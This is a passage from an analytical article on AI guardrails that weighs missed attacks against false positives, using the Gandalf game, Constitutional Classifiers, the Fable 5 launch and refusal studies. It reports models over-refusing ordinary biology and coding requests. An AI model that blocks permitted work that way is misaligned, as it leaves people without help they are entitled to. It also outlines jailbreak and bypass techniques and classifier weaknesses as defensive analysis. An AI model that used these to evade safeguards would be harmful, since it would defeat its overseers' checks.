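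These differences don't prove that the answers were worse. A shorter answer may be better, and a model can word the same answer differently each time. To find out whether users lost anything, someone would have to grade the answers for correctness and usefulness.

### Narrow applications and the selection of players

Pfister and colleagues conclude that restricting an application to a narrow task makes it easier to defend. With every model, players solved fewer levels on average in the summarizing and wizard applications than in the general one. With GPT-4, for instance, they averaged 1.28 levels in the summarizing application, 1.37 in the wizard application and 1.73 in the general one.

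The results for the final level seem to contradict this. The paper reports that 2.9% of players beat the combined defence in the general application, compared with 6.3% in the summarizing application and 6.4% in the wizard one. The likeliest explanation is that the players who reached the final level differed between applications:

| Application | Passed all three single-defence levels | Beat the final level, as a share of all players | Beat the final level, as a share of those who passed the earlier ones |
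|---|---|---|---|
| General | 24.4% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Summarizing | 6.3% | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| Wizards | 15.7% | 1.0% | 6.4% |

About one in four players got through the earlier levels of the general application, but only one in 16 did so in the summarizing application. The players who reached the final level of the summarizing application were therefore probably more skilled or more determined, so they could have done better at that level even if its defence was stronger.

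Selection also explains why, in the general application with GPT-4, attackers failed in 93% of sessions against the long system prompt alone but in only 78% against the combined defence, which includes that prompt. Everyone who reached the combined defence had already beaten the long prompt.

However, even allowing for selection, the results only partly support the claim about narrow applications. A smaller share of all players beat the final level in the summarizing application than in the general one, but a larger share did so in the wizard application. These shares represent few people. If the players were split about equally between applications, 0.4% would be around 20 people. The defences also differed between applications, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a narrower task. For example, the word check in the general application looked for terms like "password", while the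 one in the wizard application blocked any message that didn't mention a wizard.

The reported percentages may also include players who never tried the final level, since the percentages match the share who beat it divided by the share who passed the earlier levels. Success rates are much higher when the researchers count only sessions at the final level, ranging by model from 0% to 22% in the general application, 17% to 42% in the summarizing one and 12% to 22% in the wizard one. The data support the claim that narrow applications stopped more players at the early levels, but they don't show which application had the strongest final defence.

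### How layers combine

Developers often put several controls in a row and block a request if any of them flags it. Suppose that the first layer has miss rate *m*₁ and false positive rate *f*₁, and the second has *m*₂ and *f*₂. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are:

- miss rate = *m*₁ × *m*₂
- false positive rate = *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁ × *f*₂

Miss rates multiply across two layers because an attack has to get past both, while false positive rates nearly add because either layer can block a legitimate request. Two layers that each miss 20% of attacks and wrongly block 1% of legitimate requests would together miss 4% and wrongly block 1.99%.

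The gain is smaller if both layers tend to miss the same attacks. For two layers with the same miss rate *m*, the combined miss rate is *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*), where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The same correlation among false positives reduces the cost to users, because the layers then block many of the same requests. For the two layers above, the results are:

| Correlation | Combined miss rate | Combined false positive rate |
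|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 4% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.5% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 20% | 1.0% |

The correlation between the attacks two layers miss can differ from the correlation between the legitimate users they block. The worst pair for a developer misses the same attacks but blocks different legitimate users.

Pfister and colleagues tested how much their three defences overlapped. They took the last prompt from each session at the single-defence levels of the general and wizard applications, discarded those that the short instruction alone could stop, and resubmitted the rest to all three defences. Only 14.5% of the attacks were stopped by all three defences, while 87% were stopped by at least one. The defences caught different attacks, so combining them helped.

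The 87% is probably too optimistic for a persistent attacker. Players had written each prompt to beat one particular defence, not all three, and nobody could revise the resubmitted prompts after a block. The test was therefore a fixed one, even though persistent attackers wrote the prompts. Nasr and colleagues report that their adaptive attacks still got through several guardrails combined.

In Gandalf, the combined false positive rate of three defences was close to what independent errors would produce in one test and well below it in another. On the borderline prompts with GPT-4o-mini, the defences had individual rates of 23.7%, 1.7% and 11.9%. Independent errors would give a combined rate of about 34%, and the measured rate was 32.2%. On the ordinary prompts with GPT-3.5, independent errors would give about 19%, but the measured rate was 11.0%. One likely reason is that all three defences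 included some instruction to protect the password, so the model may have refused the same harmless prompts each time.

Blocking whenever any layer flags a request isn't always the best rule. Three layers that each either flag a request or don't allow 256 possible rules, and Pfister and colleagues searched them all for the one with the highest developer utility, using the borderline prompts to represent users:

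| λ (weight on users) | Block if any layer flags | Block only if all flag | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The best rule blocks everything when λ is 0 and nothing when λ is 1. At 0.25, blocking whenever any layer raises a flag does as well as the best rule, but at 0.75 it does worse than blocking only when all three do. Part of the best rule's advantage at the middle values of λ may be luck, because there are so many rules and so few borderline prompts.

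Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors. When Dziemian and colleagues tried out on the other models 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, 44% to 81% succeeded, depending on the model. Two filters built on language models may also share weaknesses. A permission check in ordinary code is less likely to share them, because its decision doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is.

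### Ending a session after repeated flags

A developer can also reduce the number of attempts instead of the success rate of each one. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, limiting an attacker to 10 independent attempts instead of 100 lowers the chance of at least one success from 63% to under 10%.

Pfister and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea, ending a session once the defence had flagged a set number of prompts. They selected successful sessions in which none of the three defences had caught the final attack, then ran all the earlier prompts from those sessions through the defences. Ending the session after three flags from the combined defence would have stopped 75% of these attacks. Most attackers fail several times before they succeed, so a defence that misses the successful prompt can still detect them from their earlier attempts.

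How much the defence disrupts legitimate users depends on how often they set it off. At GPT-4's 1.9% false positive rate on ordinary prompts, fewer than one session in 1,000 would reach three flags within 10 prompts. At its 26.3% rate on borderline prompts, about half would. Both figures assume that flags are independent, as the researchers' calculation does, but wrongful blocks probably affect the same people repeatedly.

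The researchers also made their simulated users' sessions as long as the attackers', which may overstate the burden on users in an application where most people ask one or two questions. On the borderline prompts with λ at 0.4, the best limit was two flags.

The 75% comes from replaying old sessions, and those players didn't know that a third flag would end the game. An attacker who knew might test ideas elsewhere first or make fewer careless attempts. A session limit also does little to stop an attacker who can open a new session. To limit attempts, the developer has to count flags against something harder to replace, such as a verified account. A wrongly flagged user then risks losing the account as well as the conversation.

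## Block rates measured on live traffic

A company that runs a guardrail on its own service can count how often the guardrail blocks what people send. Fixed test sets and attack competitions use prompts that somebody wrote or chose for the purpose, whereas live traffic contains the real mix of homework, code, recipes and medical questions. The company therefore doesn't have to guess how far a set like XSTest differs from ordinary use.

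Live requests don't come with labels, however. A block rate is the share of all requests that a control blocks, rightly or wrongly. With *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false positive rate,

block rate = *b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*

When attacks are rare, the first term is tiny and the block rate is close to the false positive rate. The filter in the opening example blocked 1.01% of its million requests and had a false positive rate of 1%. A low block rate is therefore good evidence that a control blocks few legitimate requests. We can infer almost nothing about the miss rate from it, because the log records a missed attack as an ordinary allowed request.

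Reviewing a sample of the log helps measure false blocks but not missed attacks. In that example, a reviewer would find about nine attacks among 1,000 blocked requests, but would have to read about 198,000 of the requests that passed to find a single missed attack. Operators therefore have to measure misses with staged attacks, and they can combine a block rate with an attack result only if both come from the same system at the same threshold.

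Outsiders usually can't repeat an operator's count of blocked requests, and the operator decides which figures to publish. The block rate can fall even if the control hasn't improved, if blocked users stop asking certain questions or move to a competitor.

### Constitutional Classifiers

In January 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a way to train guardrails from a set of written rules called a constitution (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). For chemical weapons, the constitution allows explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications but forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

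A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers for each category. The developers then translate and paraphrase these, disguise them with known jailbreak methods, and have a model invent further attacks. They add a large pool of harmless material to reduce false positives, and fine-tune two language models on all of it. One becomes an input classifier that reads the prompt, and the other an output classifier that estimates, after every token (a word or part of one), how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there. Users can start reading at once because the output classifier doesn't need a finished answer.

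Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, to test a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports. None of the jailbreaks in these reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave, although nine succeeded on more than six.

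One report at first seemed to show that all ten had been broken. This was because a fault in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this fault.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. The researchers had put security first, and they call the refusal rate impractical. They went on to build improved versions, so the paper contains results for several systems:

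| System | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic | Evidence of security |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, all four kinds of weapon | about 44% | Thousands of hours of human attacks, no universal jailbreak |
| Improved version, same field | about 1.74% | A replay of prompts from the human test |
| Improved version, chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | Automated attacks, of which under 5% succeeded |

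The often-quoted rise of 0.38 points was measured on a system that the bounty participants never attacked. The developers tested that system's security with a fixed set of disguised prompts, including some disguises they had left out of training. Without the classifiers, 86% of those prompts succeeded. The classifiers reduced that rate substantially, but the test did not include attackers who could revise their prompts.

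The 0.38-point rise was measured on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations by free and paying users. It amounts to 19 extra refusals, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The figure is an average across all users, and Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions, which most users rarely ask. Running the classifiers increased the compute needed to serve the model by 23.7%.

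### A cascade that checks most traffic cheaply

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two ways around the earlier design. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a harmful question through a harmless file of computer code and ask the model to put them together. An attacker could also have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that an output classifier given only the answer did not flag it.

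The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt that produced it. This was harder to fool but cost about 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, they arranged the checks as a cascade. The final version, built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, works as follows:

1. While the model writes its answer, a linear probe reads numbers that the model has already computed internally. The probe takes a weighted sum of them, which costs almost nothing, and the system averages the result over recent tokens so that one odd word can't set it off.
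2. If the averaged score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. About 5.5% of traffic gets this far.
3. The classifier reads the prompt and answer together and gives its own score.
4. The system combines the scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

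As in the two-stage system that *PGuard* describes, the more compute-intensive second stage runs on only a small share of traffic and can't catch what the first stage misses. The probe can be oversensitive because its flags lead to review by the second stage, not to refusal. About one in 110 escalated exchanges ends in refusal. The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so their combined score is more accurate than either alone.

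The researchers measured the refusal rate in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system judges real requests without its verdicts reaching users. Over a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on 1 December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The paper compares this system with three others:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals on live traffic |
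|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a block rate of 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% they list for their version of the earlier design. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, which would be a fall of 87%. That comparison is less close, because the 0.38% came from a sample of conversations, each of which may contain many queries, and the topics, thresholds and models had also changed.

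Most of the drop in refusals shown in the table came with the exchange classifier. The cascade of two classifiers kept the refusal rate about the same with less than a fifth of the compute, partly because of newer models and more efficient software. The probe cut compute by a further factor of eight, but refusals rose slightly. The differences in refusal rate also depend partly on where the developers chose to set each threshold.

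The developers had set the thresholds of the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the public log of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the same systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. A developer with no traffic yet could therefore use a public log to estimate the block rate roughly, to within a factor of two or three, at least for a narrow guardrail like these. The general-purpose guardrails in the *PGuard* comparison blocked far more of WildChat, but they screen for many kinds of harm, not only help with weapons.

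### What one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts means

The security column gives the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attacker queries, not a miss rate. Cunningham and colleagues gave attackers eight questions about weapons and counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack method got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The final system had 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, after an estimated 1,736 hours of work.

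An attacker may send thousands of queries while developing one method, and once the method works, it may work nearly every time. A rate of one in 198,000 therefore doesn't mean that 197,999 of every 198,000 attacks would fail. The time needed to find a method may be more informative, and the one vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find.

One success is also too few to rank the systems confidently. If the final system were as easy to break as the earlier design, testers would still have about a 15% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in its smaller number of attempts. The bounties and questions changed between some of the tests too.

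The results have also worsened as testers put in more effort. The 2025 bounty produced no universal jailbreak of the prototype. Later testers attacked a two-classifier system with a refusal rate low enough for practical use, and found four methods that got it to answer every target question with half the detail of an unguarded model. In the bounty for the cascade without a probe, no method got fully detailed answers to all the questions, but experts working outside the bounty, with automated tools and substantial effort, did find universal jailbreaks.

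According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also runs a screen that takes little compute before a more careful one. Its first stage checks whether the topic is a dangerous field such as biology, whereas Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak. A topic filter would send most biology students to the second stage, which uses more computing time, but they could still get answers if that stage is accurate.

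### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that extended this work to more subjects. They screen for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, some kinds of advanced AI development, and distillation, or copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers. The company gave the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted partners under the name Mythos 5.

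When a classifier fires in Anthropic's apps, the request goes to a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a request made through the API instead fails and returns a reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback. A false positive can therefore lower the quality of an answer in the apps and prevent any answer through the API.

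By design, the classifiers block some requests that Anthropic considers likely to be harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A larger margin reduces misses, since a harmful request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It also limits what a minor jailbreak achieves, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches requests inside the margin, which are probably harmless.

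Researchers at Amazon soon found a bypass that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When the US government learned of their report, it placed export controls on the model on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic believed the bypass had reached only the margin, because several weaker models could do the same work.

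Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, but doesn't say how many more. Without the matching false positive rate, a block rate against one known technique gives only part of the classifier's operating point.

The safety margin was widest for biology. Anthropic said in its launch post that Fable 5 would fall back on most requests related to biology and chemistry, and later wrote that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The company wasn't sure that its older, narrower bioweapons filter was enough for a model this capable, and waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

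Even a perfect classifier would have left some risk that block and miss rates don't measure. According to the system card, a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unguarded model's biological abilities, for example by stealing the model.

### Complaints at launch

Users objected within hours. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes an infectious disease modeller whose greeting, "Hello", triggered the safeguards. In *False Positives*, developers told it-daily that some routine programming tasks caused a fallback, apparently because a file contained words like "unsafe" or "hook". Goldman's (2026) *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

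Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* suggests a possible explanation for the blocked greeting. The checks cover everything the model reads, including its memory of earlier conversations, attached files and search results. Someone who works on infectious diseases might already have had material in any of these that set off the biology classifier. A false positive rate measured on isolated prompts would miss such cases.

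The complaints show which kinds of legitimate work set off the classifiers, but not how often. The Register estimates that there are 18 to 30 million users, so even a very low rate of false blocks would produce many complaints. Logs of blocks also miss some effects on users. Axios reports in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

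*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some also withheld their private prompts because Anthropic had begun keeping all traffic for 30 days. Anthropic says it needs the stored data to find new attacks and reduce false positives, so better measurement means users lose some privacy.

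### The August revision

In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution to cover harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. The change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now mostly reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, by then to the newer Opus 5.

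The 85% is a single figure across Anthropic's products, which did not all get the new classifier at the same time. According to the help page, it reached Claude's apps and Anthropic's developer platform on 6 August, with the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow.

A relative reduction also doesn't tell readers the remaining rate. If almost all biology queries fell back before the change, and people kept asking the same questions, then roughly 15% still did afterwards. That would be a great improvement for a nurse with an occasional question, but still a nuisance for someone who asks twenty a day and sees about three of them fall back.

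Nor did Anthropic publish a miss rate alongside the reduction. It says only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, where dual-use means useful for both good and harm. The 85% can't fill the gap. Suppose that the old classifier produced 10,000 biology fallbacks in a week, of which 50 were for harmful requests:

| | Harmless requests that fell back | Harmful requests that fell back | Reduction in fallbacks |
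|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 9,950 | 50 | – |
| New classifier, no loss of security | 1,450 | 50 | 85.0% |
| New classifier, serious loss of security | 1,450 | 10 | 85.4% |

In the last row, the new classifier lets through 40 harmful requests that the old one caught, yet the published figure would hardly change. Anthropic may well have tested for this, and retraining a classifier can reduce both errors at once. But outsiders can't tell from the reduction whether the company improved the tradeoff between the two errors or only reduced one by increasing the other.

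The count of false positives also depends on what the operator intends to block. Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its scope. A vaccine researcher's virology question is within scope, so Anthropic would count sending it to the weaker model as correct. It is a false positive under the definition used here, which includes every legitimate request that a control reroutes. The operator's false positive rate can therefore fall without making the researcher's work any easier.

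The published figures show less improvement for cybersecurity than for biology. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, Axios reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The same announcement repeated the 85% figure for biology, which probably refers to the August reduction rather than a further one. Anthropic's documentation says Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

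### Queries, sessions and traffic

Two different fallback rates for Fable 5 circulated after its launch. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem* attributes to Anthropic a rate of about 0.05% of queries. But Anthropic said in its launch post that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, and gave no per-query figure.

The numbers could both be true, because a longer session has more chances of a flag, just as a persistent attacker has more chances of success. The table assumes that flags are independent. It shows the share of sessions affected at 0.05% per query and, in reverse, the rate per query that would affect 5% of sessions:

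| Queries per session | Sessions affected at 0.05% per query | Rate per query that affects 5% of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 0.005% |

At 100 queries per session the two published figures agree almost exactly. At ten, they differ by a factor of ten.

There are still reasons to doubt the 0.05% figure. It matches the rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their cascade, which guarded a different model and screened only for weapons, so a reporter may have confused the two systems. It is also hard to reconcile with Fable 5's launch. If almost all biology queries fell back and fallbacks made up 0.05% of queries, then at most about one query in 2,000 was about biology. That seems low for a general chatbot, though less so if automated coding requests dominate the traffic. Anthropic may have given a per-query figure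 elsewhere, but the session figure is the one to use for the launch.

The Register wrote that it was unclear whether the false positive rate was above or below 5%. The rate across sessions can't be above 5% if Anthropic's figure is right, because that figure includes correct blocks as well as wrongful ones. The rate for biology questions at launch must have been far higher.

Flags are unlikely to be independent. The help page warns that a user who switches back to Fable 5 may trigger the safeguards again, because the original request is still in the conversation. If flags always came in groups of five within a session, a rate of 0.05% per query would affect only 1% of 100-query sessions, but each would be interrupted five times.

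Neither rate measures how many answers come from the weaker model. After a fallback, the app stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. A flag on the third of 20 queries can therefore send 18 answers to the weaker model, while the log records one flagged query and one affected session. Some users also pay for requests blocked by mistake, because Anthropic charges for certain requests that it blocks before any answer begins, including biology requests. Its reasons are that charging deters coordinated attacks and that false positives are rarest in those categories.

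A small share of total traffic can be a large share of some organizations' requests. At launch, Fable 5 also had a control on advanced AI development that weakened the model's answers without telling the user. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The control would have weakened the answers to 30% of those organizations' requests if they sent 0.1% of all traffic, or 3% if they were heavy users who sent 1%.

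Anthropic made this control visible within two days, after researchers accused it of secret sabotage. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because attackers can probe them, whereas hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Hiding a control deprives persistent attackers of feedback, but it also prevents legitimate users from noticing and reporting false positives, so the operator loses one of the few checks on its own estimate of how often they occur.

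## What false alarms and approval prompts cost users

A block rate counts every wrongful block as one event. One block may cost a student ten seconds of rewording, while another stops a laboratory's automated analysis overnight. To weigh these harms against the attacks that a control prevents, a developer needs to know what blocks do to people. Researchers and companies have measured some of the costs far better than others:

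| Cost to a legitimate user | What the measurements cover |
|---|---|
| A lost answer | How often models refuse, and how users rate refusals |
| A worse answer | Changes in length and wording, and ratings of vague answers |
| Delay | Added response time, but rarely the time users spend finding another way |
| Money | Little beyond the operator's own computing costs |
| Retries | What users type after a refusal, in logs of older chatbots |
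| A switch to a less protected tool | How many programmers turn off approval prompts |
| Suspicion of an innocent user | Almost nothing directly |

### How users judge refusals

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors send a prompt to two models and vote for the better answer. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The labels included ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morality; technical refusals, which cite something the model can't do, such as look up today's gold price; and disclaimers, which give a warning of either kind but still attempt the task.

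| Response | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When one model refused on ethical grounds and the other gave an ordinary answer, voters preferred the refusal only 4% of the time. Answers with an ethical warning did about as well as ordinary ones, so voters seem to have minded the lack of an answer more than the warning.

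Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse than technical ones because they imply a judgement of the user's intentions. This comparison is the closest the data come to measuring how being suspected affects users, but it can't confirm Pasch's explanation, because the two kinds of refusal follow different kinds of prompt. Some of the prompts also deserved a refusal. Voters were more forgiving when the prompt was highly sensitive, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked.

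A developer who uses a language model to grade answers may underestimate how much users dislike ethical refusals. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) found that AI judges rate these refusals significantly more favourably than human users do, but found no such gap for technical refusals.

### Whether people give up after a refusal

A vote doesn't show what someone with only one chatbot would do next. Comparing how often people continue after refusals and after answers would be misleading, because people who send risky prompts tend to stop sooner whatever the response.

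Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, gets around this by using the randomness in models' output. A model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical prompt in another. If only chance decides which user gets the refusal, any average difference in what the users do next comes from the refusal. Kireyev estimates

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

Here T is 1 if the model's first response is a refusal. Y(1) is 1 if the user would send another message after a refusal, and Y(0) is 1 if the user would send one after an answer. So τ is the average effect of a refusal on whether the user sends another message, among users who received a refusal.

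Kireyev applied the method to public logs of 15 models, divided into 19 samples, of which 13 allowed a precise estimate. In seven of those, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six samples showed no clear effect. Adjusting for prompts changed some estimates greatly. For Koala-13B, an early open model, it reduced the estimated drop from 21 points to 3, and the remaining 3 points could be due to chance.

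A user who sends another message after a refusal isn't necessarily satisfied. In one sample of GPT-3.5 conversations, refusals appeared to raise the share of users who continued by 8.2 percentage points, although the interval around that estimate includes zero. Of all messages that followed a refusal, 41% were empty, which made the model try again. Of the rest, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. An operator who tracked only engagement would have counted these retries as a success, and can't tell from the log whether they came from a frustrated legitimate user or a persistent attacker.

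The effect also depends on who is using the model. A refusal by GPT-4o led to a drop of 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic but 2.9 points in one selected for risky prompts. Both samples come from a research site with many enthusiasts and testers, so neither figure should be applied directly to a bank's help desk.

These estimates don't isolate false positives. Kireyev included only prompts that a moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky, and didn't establish which were legitimate. The method also assumes that nothing unmeasured, such as a jailbreak phrase, affects both the refusal and the user's persistence. It works worst on the strictest models, because it needs similar prompts that were sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Llama-2-13B refused 68% of its risky prompts, leaving too few answers for comparison. A separate filter that always blocks the same prompt would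 leave almost nothing to compare.

### Softer refusals

Developers can change how a model refuses without changing how often it refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 people in the US eight exchanges each, producing 3,840 sets of ratings. Every participant was given a motive to imagine. A request for classic jokes, for example, might come from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone looking for material to offend people. The model's response took one of five forms: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance or a full answer. Partial compliance means a general answer that leaves out usable details and doesn't say that the model is refusing.

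Participants liked full answers best. Of the other responses, partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction the least, with less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal. Redirections and refusals with reasons fell between the two. But the nine models the researchers also tested used partial compliance less often than other refusals, and the reward models that developers use in training often ranked it last.

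Partial compliance may look better in this experiment than it is in practice, because participants rated each response immediately, before they could discover that something was missing. A user who gets a flat refusal at least knows to look elsewhere, while a deliberately vague answer can waste hours of their time. When users will act on the instructions they ask for, a refusal with reasons may be better despite its lower rating.

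Satisfaction ratings also can't show which refusals were mistakes, because participants preferred full answers even when playing someone with a harmful aim. Those playing harmful users reacted more negatively to correct refusals than those playing innocent users did to mistaken ones. But the motives were imaginary, and real users with work to finish may care more about a mistaken refusal.

### The burden on biological research

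Average effects say little about the people whose work repeatedly resembles an attack. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, measured how often models refuse requests about designing and studying proteins. They wrote 47 tasks in three versions, which differ mainly in the protein involved:

- In the benign version, it is a human protein with no biosecurity flag.
- In the borderline version, it comes from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory, or one that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen.
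- In the dual-use version, it is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls.

In May 2026, the researchers sent these 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each. Three other language models classified the responses. The strict refusal rate, which counts outright refusals and evasive answers, was 30.2% overall. It rises to 31.5% when empty or off-topic responses are added, and to 47.3% when partial answers are added. Excluding one model that the researchers added later, the strict rate was 20.0% for benign prompts, 33.6% for borderline ones and 41.8% for dual-use ones.

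Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the benign prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Three other Claude models refused about a third. The remaining 13 models refused 6% or less, so how often a biologist was refused depended heavily on which model they used.

In an automated workflow, a single refusal can stop the whole workflow, because later steps may need the output of earlier ones. Even if the model refuses only 3% of requests, a workflow with ten requests has a 26% chance of at least one refusal, assuming refusals are independent.

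### Why a refusal rate misranks models

It is tempting to treat the model that refuses most as the safest. But a high refusal rate can come from refusing dangerous requests, harmless ones or both. Weidener and colleagues therefore use Youden's J, which subtracts the refusal rate on benign prompts from the rate on dual-use prompts. If every dual-use prompt deserves a refusal, then

J = (1 − *m*) − *f*

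where *m* is the miss rate and *f* the false positive rate. A model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both score 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

| Model | Overall refusal rate | Benign | Dual-use | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
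| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts but hardly distinguished between benign and dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate and first by J. Claude Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts more than twice as often, so on this test the change burdened legitimate users heavily without stopping any more dual-use prompts. It might have helped against persistent attackers, whom the test didn't include.

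J is an imperfect measure, partly because not every dual-use prompt deserves a refusal. For example, one is a request for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards an antidote. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts with an explicitly harmful aim and no defensive purpose, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused those 96% of the time. Using them in place of the dual-use prompts raises its J from 0.13 to 0.92 and its rank from eighth to second, while Grok 4.20 stays first. J also gives both types of error equal weight, which would suit few real applications.

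### Who has trouble proving good faith

Refusal rates also varied by task within biology. For benign proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. As with the Fable 5 fallbacks, a tool can be nearly useless for one kind of work even when the average rate is modest.

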